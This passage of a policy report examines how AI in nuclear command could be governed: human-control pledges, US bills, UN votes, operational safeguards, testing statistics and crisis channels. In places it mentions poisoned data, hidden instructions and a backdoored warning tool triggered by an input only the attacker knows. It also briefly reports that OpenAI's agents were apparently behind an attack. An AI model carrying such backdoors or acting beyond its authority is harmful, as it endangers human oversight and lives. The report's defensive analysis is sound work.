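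The second paragraph has the most obvious weakness, because the rival can comply only if it knows that the routers carry nuclear data. The defender must either tell the rival or accept that accidents will happen. The words "designed to do so" are also open to dispute. A general remote-access tool can delete files, so a strict reading would ban most spying. A loose reading would allow a modular program that needs only one more component to shut down the network.

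Two hours is too long to wait for an answer during a nine-minute outage, and it may be too short for a government to answer accurately, since it might not know what its own agencies or software have done. After Hugging Face disclosed the attack in July 2026, OpenAI needed four days to work out that its own agents were probably responsible.

The sixth paragraph would reassure an opponent worried about overreaction, but it conflicts with the American list of 2018 and possibly with Russia's clause on retaliation. A government that relies on nuclear threats to protect its command network would probably refuse to sign. Even if it signed, its opponent might doubt that the promise would hold after a cyberattack disabled most of that network.

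Military planners would object most to the seventh, because it would take away a useful way to weaken missile defences in a conventional war. It would also encourage the entanglement of systems that ought to be kept apart, because a state could protect its conventional communications by routing them through the same equipment as its nuclear warning data.

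## How AI in nuclear command could be governed

A cyber red line works only if an opponent respects it. Rules on AI depend less on other states, because each government can limit the software in its own nuclear command system without anyone's agreement. At least five of the nine nuclear-armed states have said that humans should decide whether to use nuclear weapons. They have said much less about the warning, analysis and planning that come before the decision, where AI has more uses. In March 2026 the head of US Strategic Command described AI and machine learning as "now integral" to its mission because they help to interpret "vast data streams", according to *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026), a speech by Daryl Kimball, director of the Arms Control Association.

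### What governments have promised

The broadest American promise, in the Defense Department's 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, is to keep a human "in the loop" for "all actions critical to informing and executing" a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. The word "informing" extends the promise to some of the work before a decision, such as assessing whether an attack is under way. But the department did not list the critical actions or explain what the human has to do, so an officer who forwards an AI assessment without reading it could arguably count as being in the loop.

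Britain and France have made a nearly identical commitment. On 16 November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed to a narrower one, to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". A government could keep that promise and still let software identify an attack, estimate its size and rank the responses, as long as a person made the final choice.

Four of the five nuclear powers recognised by the NPT, all but Russia, had made statements of this kind by 2025. Participants in a workshop that year found no agreement on what the statements meant in practice, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025). News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026) reports that India told a UN committee in October 2026 that humans should make the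 decision to use nuclear weapons, but like Biden and Xi, India referred only to that decision.

American support for the broader wording may be fading. The State Department included it in a declaration on military AI in February 2023, but left it out of the version that other countries endorsed that November. The status of the 2022 review under the present administration is also uncertain.

### Bills in Congress

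Congress declared in section 1638 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025 that AI should not compromise "the principle of requiring positive human actions" in carrying out a president's nuclear decisions, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration*. The principle is limited, because a launch crew that turned its keys would satisfy it even if the president had acted on a false warning. The section is also only a statement of policy and includes no test for compliance.

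The Senate Armed Services Committee proposed firmer rules in the fiscal year 2027 bill it finished in June 2026. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that the bill would forbid the military to use AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". More generally, the committee wants people to be able to supervise autonomous weapons and military AI, intervene, and take over manually. The military would have to keep records of the data and logic behind target selection, and store reports of failures and near misses in one place. The Pentagon's testing office would check how systems perform against opponents who adapt, although the administration has proposed cutting the office's budget by two-thirds.

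The nuclear ban would probably not cover a warning program that presented an attack to the president as certain, because the program would not itself decide to launch. The committee also left out a ban on AI for nuclear targeting, which Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed a few days earlier. The committee's general rules might fill part of the gap, but it framed them around the use of force, and a warning program does not itself use force.

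None of this was law in mid-November 2026. The House passed its bill in July by 219 votes to 206. The bill contains a programme for tracking AI incidents and vulnerabilities, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. The Senate failed to open debate on its version the same month. Congress still had to negotiate and pass a joint text when it returned after the November elections, according to Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026), and disputes over military spending and Iran made the outcome uncertain.

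### The votes at the United Nations

On 1 December 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted its first resolution on AI in nuclear command, drafted by Austria, Mexico and four other states. Resolution 80/23, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), demands that humans keep control and oversight of nuclear command systems. It also urges nuclear-armed states to publish policies that put this into practice and rule out systems that "autonomously initiate decisions" on nuclear use. The resolution is not legally binding.

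The vote was 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions. The opponents were the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel, North Korea, Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025). China, India and Pakistan abstained, so no nuclear-armed state supported the text.

Maÿlis Mennesson and Manoj Harjani of RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, describe the objections to the resolution. Russia thought the nuclear-armed states should discuss the subject among themselves first. The United States, Britain and France complained that the resolution left out the benefits AI might bring to nuclear command, and China gave similar reasons for abstaining. Pakistan thought the resolution left out risks outside nuclear command, as well as differences in how states run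 their systems and how much they disclose.

The complaint about benefits is partly fair, because the Assembly mentioned that AI could help to verify disarmament but not that it might improve warning. The governments that complained also voted against a text that took note of their own pledges. One reason may be that the Assembly went further than those pledges by demanding control over the whole command system. It did not define "control" or "oversight", and nobody can approve every result of a program that filters satellite images many times a minute. Human control of such a program would have to mean choosing its settings, checking samples of its output and being able to stop it.

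The Assembly also passed a wider resolution on military AI, by 167 votes to 5. *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) reports that the United States opposed it as a step towards "centralized control over a critical technology". According to *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026), the resolution led to three days of informal talks in Geneva in June 2026, the first such meeting under UN auspices.

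Other meetings in 2026 did little to close the gap. The NPT review conference ended in May without consensus, so its members agreed on no joint text about AI (Jiji Press, *U.N. Panel Adopts Japan-Led Nuke Abolition Resolution*, 2026). In December, the 75 parties to the treaty banning nuclear weapons called on nuclear-armed states to ensure human control. All nine of those states boycotted the conference, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.N. weapons conference, warning of AI use, urges nuclear nations*.

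| Commitment | What humans must control | Status | What it leaves undefined |
|---|---|---|---|
| US review, 2022 | Actions critical to informing and executing the president's decision | Policy statement; standing unclear in late 2026 | Which actions are critical; what the human must do |
| Biden–Xi statement, 2024 | The decision to use nuclear weapons | Political statement | Every stage before the decision |
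| US act for fiscal year 2025 | Execution of the president's decision | Statement of policy in law | Warning and advice; how to check compliance |
| Senate committee bill for fiscal year 2027 | The decision to launch or detonate | Not law in mid-November 2026 | Where advice ends and a decision begins |
| UN resolution 80/23, 2025 | The whole nuclear command system | Not binding | The meaning of "control" and "oversight" |

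### From a principle to working rules

The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) argues that governments must turn the broad principle into operational safeguards. To see what these might involve, suppose that at 2 a.m. during a crisis, a program that combines satellite and radar data reports with 95% confidence that five missiles are heading for the capital.

The government first needs rules about what such a program may do. It could let the program detect and classify launches but forbid it to change alert levels, send orders or rank nuclear options. In February 2026 more than 60 specialists discussed such limits at a meeting described in the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026). One of the resulting policy options would require a new review, new tests and fresh authorisation before any tool moves to a more sensitive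 task. Otherwise, staff with a good tool for summarising maintenance records might start using it on intelligence reports because it is already on their computers. Any assessment that AI helped to write should also carry a label, and analysts should keep the label when they quote the assessment elsewhere. This would address Shanahan's worry that officials might rely on AI without knowing it.

The officers on duty need evidence that has not passed through the AI program. A rule could require them to telephone a radar site and ask what its own equipment shows before they describe the attack as confirmed. The site would have to use separate software, and any classifier there should have been trained on different data. If nobody answers, the report to the president should make clear that the check has not taken place.

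A figure of 95% alone would not help the officers much. The display should also show which sensors detected the missiles, which should have but did not, and how well the program performed in tests under similar conditions. It should show whether the program already accounts for the crisis, so that the officers do not count it twice. Engineers could avoid this double counting by displaying only a likelihood ratio and leaving the prior odds to the officers. Officers would need training to use the ratio, and it would still rest on simulated attacks.

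Time to disagree is harder to guarantee because the missile's flight time sets the deadline. If the program makes the assessment three minutes faster, commanders could reserve those minutes for checking it instead of asking the president for an earlier decision. One panellist at the February meeting thought delay could calm a crisis by giving diplomats time to talk.

Officers also need the authority to disagree. If an officer doubts the program, the president should hear the doubt together with the program's conclusion, and the officer's career should not suffer. Commanders could test whether officers disagree when they should by slipping false assessments into exercises and counting how many the officers reject. The exercises would also need correct assessments, because an officer who rejected everything would catch every false one. The West Point cadets who followed wrong advice about 8%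 of the time provide a rough comparison.

A log should record the sensor data, the AI program's version and output, and what each person saw and did. Investigators could then tell whether an officer caught an error or was merely lucky, though this would help more in the next crisis than in the current one. The program must not be able to alter its own log, and the log needs strong protection because an intruder could use it to learn how the command system works.

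Staff must also be able to work without the program, which takes practice. Participants in the 2025 workshop worried that people would lose their skills by relying on machines. Commanders could switch the AI off for some training shifts each month and measure the officers' speed and mistakes. Being able to work without the AI would also protect against a supplier withdrawing its model or changing the terms of use. The Federation of American Scientists cites a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon in early 2026 as a sign of how government and industry can clash.

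Finally, somebody on duty must have the authority to disconnect the program if they suspect a hacker has compromised it. They would have to tell everyone who received its recent assessments, since disconnecting it does not correct conclusions people have already drawn. Engineers should restore it only from a copy they have reason to trust.

An attacker might plant false signs of an intrusion to make the staff switch off a working program. A good fallback reduces the harm from an unnecessary shutdown, so the attacker gains less from the trick and the staff can act on weaker evidence of an intrusion. If an unnecessary shutdown is one-ninth as harmful as continuing to trust a compromised program, the staff should disconnect the program once the probability of compromise passes 10%. If they cannot do the job without it, the threshold is much higher, and they may keep using a program they distrust.

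These rules concern people as much as software. In a paper for the February meeting, Ankit Panda of the Carnegie Endowment notes that the United States already screens the reliability of people who work with nuclear weapons. He thinks this programme will have to expand as AI enters nuclear command, partly because some people have reportedly changed their behaviour after long contact with AI systems.

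### Who would check the safeguards

The Federation of American Scientists' memo on risk assessment proposes three kinds of test for AI in nuclear systems. Testers would measure how often a model invents false content, using data similar to what it would handle in service. They would watch operators use it while tired, distracted or under pressure. They would also attack it, for example with poisoned data or hidden instructions, and see how the software and its operators respond. Several Pentagon offices and the NNSA would write the testing standard, and the Pentagon's AI office would apply it with Strategic Command.

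This plan deals well with the combination of person and machine, which a test of the model alone would miss. One weakness is that Strategic Command, which wants the tool, would help decide whether it is safe. The memo also gives no pass mark, so a tester who found one invented fact in 5,000 summaries would not know whether to reject the tool.

The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* recommends fail-safe reviews that cover the whole nuclear system. These are comprehensive, independent and periodic examinations of how nuclear weapons and related systems might lead to accidental, inadvertent or unauthorised use. Jeane Kirkpatrick, a former US ambassador to the United Nations, led an American review of this kind in the early 1990s. In the article, Isabelle Williams argues that AI undermines some assumptions behind earlier reviews,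 such as the belief that systems behave largely as their designers intended.

Reviewers with this remit could notice that two warning tools from different suppliers use the same underlying model, which nobody testing either tool alone would see. But a review every few years suits a missile better than a program that changes every month, because reviewers might spend a year examining a version that is retired before they finish. Governments would therefore need a rule that certain changes, such as a new model or data source, trigger a further review.

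The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) has paid more attention to relations between states. In *Artificial Intelligence, Strategic Stability and Nuclear Risk* (2020), Vincent Boulanin and colleagues recommended that nuclear-armed states teach their officials about the limits of AI, tell one another more about how they use it, and work together on common safety problems. They also wanted states to agree on specific limits to AI in nuclear forces, which could reduce the fear that an opponent has automated its launch system. Such an agreement requires more of rivals than a national review does, and most have so far been unwilling to go beyond general statements.

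In War on the Rocks in 2024, Alice Saltini and Yanliang Pan proposed setting a maximum probability of accidental launch, an idea borrowed from civil nuclear regulation. Reactor regulators set targets for the probability of a serious accident and leave operators some freedom in how to meet them. A limit on accidental launch would cover failures in people, old hardware and AI. Advocates of a new tool would also have to show how it affects the total risk.

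The US military has applied such limits to the warheads themselves since the 1960s. Designers must keep the probability that a fault causes a nuclear explosion below one in a billion over a warhead's lifetime in normal conditions, and below one in a million in an accident such as a fire. They could check this without testing huge numbers of warheads because they relied on physical barriers that they could analyse, including parts that heat disables before it can set off the weapon. Engineers have no comparable theory of how a large neural network fails, so they would have to rely much more on trials.

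| Approach | What it examines | Who would act | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk framework, Federation of American Scientists | One AI tool and its operators | Pentagon offices, Strategic Command, NNSA | No pass mark; the user helps to judge |
| Fail-safe review, Nuclear Threat Initiative | The whole nuclear system | Independent reviewers in each country | Software may change between reviews |
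| SIPRI's proposals | Perceptions and behaviour between states | Nuclear-armed states together | Needs agreement between rivals |
| Numerical limit on accidental launch | Total probability from all causes | National authorities, perhaps to a common standard | Very hard to demonstrate |

### How many trials are enough

Suppose testers want to show that an AI warning tool makes a dangerous error less than once in a million uses. If its true error rate is *p*, the chance of no errors in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which is close to *e*⁻ᵖⁿ when *p* is small. If the tool makes no errors in those trials, the 95% upper confidence limit on its error rate is the value of *p* at which that result would occur only 5% of the time. This happens when *pn* is about 3, so the limit is about 3/*n*.

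Three thousand trials without an error show that a tool's error rate is below one in 1,000. Showing that it is below one in a million takes about three million error-free trials, or about 4.7 million trials if the tool makes a single error.

A computer could replay three million recorded cases fairly quickly, but this would test only the software. If each trial were a 20-minute exercise with a crew, three million would take a million hours, or 500 years for one crew working 2,000 hours a year. Testers could realistically run a few thousand exercises with people, enough to support a claim of about one in 1,000.

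A limit on the probability of a dangerous error also means little unless it specifies whether it applies to each assessment or to a period of use, such as a year. A tool that makes 1,000 assessments a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a dangerous error, has about a 31% chance of making at least one such error in a year. Whether anyone acts on the error depends on the other safeguards.

Real operating experience accumulates even more slowly. Missile warning systems have been in service since about 1960 without causing a mistaken nuclear launch. By the same formula, 66 years without such a launch show only that the rate is below about 4.5% a year, even assuming that every year was equally dangerous and independent of the others. The true rate may be far lower, but the record alone cannot show that.

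The formula also assumes that the trials are independent. Developers might write 1,000 basic scenarios and change the weather, time of day and number of missiles to make 3,000 versions of each. If the tool tends to either pass all versions of a scenario or fail them all, the three million trials provide little more information than 1,000 trials would. The upper limit would then be about 0.3%, or 3,000 times what the testers believed.

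A more serious problem is that the trials must also resemble the conditions in which people will use the tool, and crises are rare. Suppose that one recorded case in 10,000 resembles a severe crisis. Three million trials would include only 300 such cases, and finding no errors in those 300 would show only that the error rate in a crisis is below 1%. A tool that failed in one crisis case out of 100, and never otherwise, would still have an average error rate of one in a million.

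Testers can write many more crisis cases, but these would reflect what the testers expect. The tool might handle all of them and still fail in a way that no tester imagined, as the Soviet warning system did in 1983.

Hackers also undermine the calculation, because they choose the inputs. Suppose a poisoned tool gives a false alarm for only one in a billion possible inputs. Three million random trials would have a 0.3% chance of finding the fault, but an attacker who planted it would know exactly which input to send. The average error rate would therefore be a poor measure of that risk. The Federation of American Scientists recommends having skilled testers search for weaknesses as an attacker would. If they find nothing, they have shown only that their own methods failed in the time available, and a later attacker may have better tools and a stolen copy of the software.

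Engineers could instead combine two checks. If each has an error rate of one in 1,000 and their errors are independent, both will fail about once in a million uses. Testers can confirm each check's error rate with only a few thousand trials, but testing the checks separately cannot show that their errors are independent. Testers would again need about three million trials of the whole system to show by testing alone that a shared fault occurs less than once in a million uses.

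Inspection can provide some of the evidence. Engineers can confirm that two sensors have different power supplies, networks and software suppliers, and that a person can read one of them directly. This separation removes many of the ways both could fail together, though it does not prove that the system meets a numerical limit. For nuclear warning, it is probably more useful than another million replays of peacetime data.

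### Secrecy and verification between rivals

Most of the evidence about these safeguards would be secret. A government has good reason to hide the weaknesses of its warning system, but secrecy also lets officials hide poor test results from critics. AI developers and nuclear officers often do not understand each other's fields, so a review needs people from both, with access to the same classified information. An independent team could report to legislators in private and publish a few facts, such as whether it saw all the software it asked for and how many of its recommendations the government had accepted. Outsiders would still have to trust the team, but they would know whether officials had obstructed it.

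Verification between rivals is much harder. Russia could show American inspectors a bunker in which two officers must turn two keys. It could not easily show that the officers' warning data had been independently checked, and technicians could change the software after the inspectors left. Inspectors who examined the system more thoroughly would learn how to attack it.

Some promises are believable without inspection because keeping them is in a state's own interest. Most leaders do not want a machine to take over their authority to launch. That reluctance weakens if they fear, as the teams in the wargame on hacked nuclear command did, that hackers or a surprise attack will stop their orders from getting through. For warning and advice, each side wants speed, which encourages it to use more AI. An unverified promise is therefore easier to believe about the launch decision than about the stages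 before it. Participants in the 2025 workshop thought states might assume the worst, that an opponent had connected its warning system directly to its launchers.

Rivals could begin by sharing information that does little to help an attacker. They could agree on what they mean by "human control", describe the types of test they use, and compare how their officers would handle a hypothetical false alarm. A government might let foreign observers watch a training exercise in which staff switch off an AI tool and continue without it. The observers would learn that the procedure exists, but not whether the real command centre follows it.

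A crisis channel requires less trust because it deals with a particular event. Axios reported in September 2026 that the United States and China had agreed to hold a dialogue on advanced AI after a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi. The American announcement included a channel for AI incidents. For that channel to help with nuclear command, the two sides would need to decide whether a faulty warning program or a stray AI agent in a military network counts as an incident, and who would answer at night and how quickly. China is not a party to the 1971 agreement under which Washington and Moscow promised to report interference with their warning systems.

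A caller might say that a warning program had failed, that staff had disconnected it, and that bombers were taking off because of a false alarm. This could prevent the other side from mistaking the bombers for an attack, but it would also reveal that part of the caller's warning system was down. The caller could instead mention only the bombers, which the other side may already have seen, and explain the cause later.

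The other side also has to answer the call. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. A channel that both governments use for minor incidents is more likely to work in a serious one, because the staff will know each other and will have exchanged honest reports before. A government could also use the channel to lie, so the receiving government should treat a message as one piece of evidence and check it against its own sensors.

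### The risk of doing without AI

Refusing AI also carries risks, as the American, British and French objections to resolution 80/23 imply. People working without AI make mistakes too, and the Federation of American Scientists' memo accepts that better analysis of warning data could give leaders more time.

Comparing the risks means counting both the mistakes an AI tool prevents and the mistakes it causes. Suppose, using invented figures, that officers working without AI misjudge ten serious alarms in every 10,000. If a new tool prevented half of these mistakes but caused two of its own, the total would fall to seven, and refusing the tool would be more dangerous than using it. If it caused ten new mistakes instead, the total would rise to 15, and working without it would be safer.

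Advocates of AI face the same testing problem as its critics. To have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement from ten mistakes to seven, researchers would need about 150,000 alarms handled with the tool and another 150,000 without it. Around 1980, American staff held about 100 conferences a year to judge possible threats. At that rate, collecting 150,000 real alarms for just one group would take about 1,500 years. Researchers would have to use simulated alarms, which may not represent a crisis well.

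This uncertainty matters less for some tasks. The Federation of American Scientists suggests that governments start with uses where mistakes are easier to contain, such as maintenance, finding software vulnerabilities, initial sorting of satellite images and helping to verify arms control agreements. A technician can check a radar part more easily than anyone can check a prediction that an opponent will launch within the hour.

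A fair comparison would also include solutions that do not use AI, as the 2025 workshop report recommends. The report notes that leaders can gain decision time in other ways, including changes in doctrine. A president who planned never to launch land-based missiles on warning alone could wait for confirmation that warheads had exploded. That would give far more time than faster software, though it might mean losing many of those missiles. Another independent radar or more staff on the night shift might prevent more errors than new software, at a more predictable cost.

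One compromise would be to let AI flag possible false alarms but never raise an alarm itself. If a signal resembled sunlight on clouds, the program could flag it for officers to check. But it could also lead them to dismiss a real alarm, and an attacker might tamper with it for that purpose. The United States could accept this risk more easily than a country whose few missiles might not survive a first strike, because it has submarines at sea that could retaliate later.
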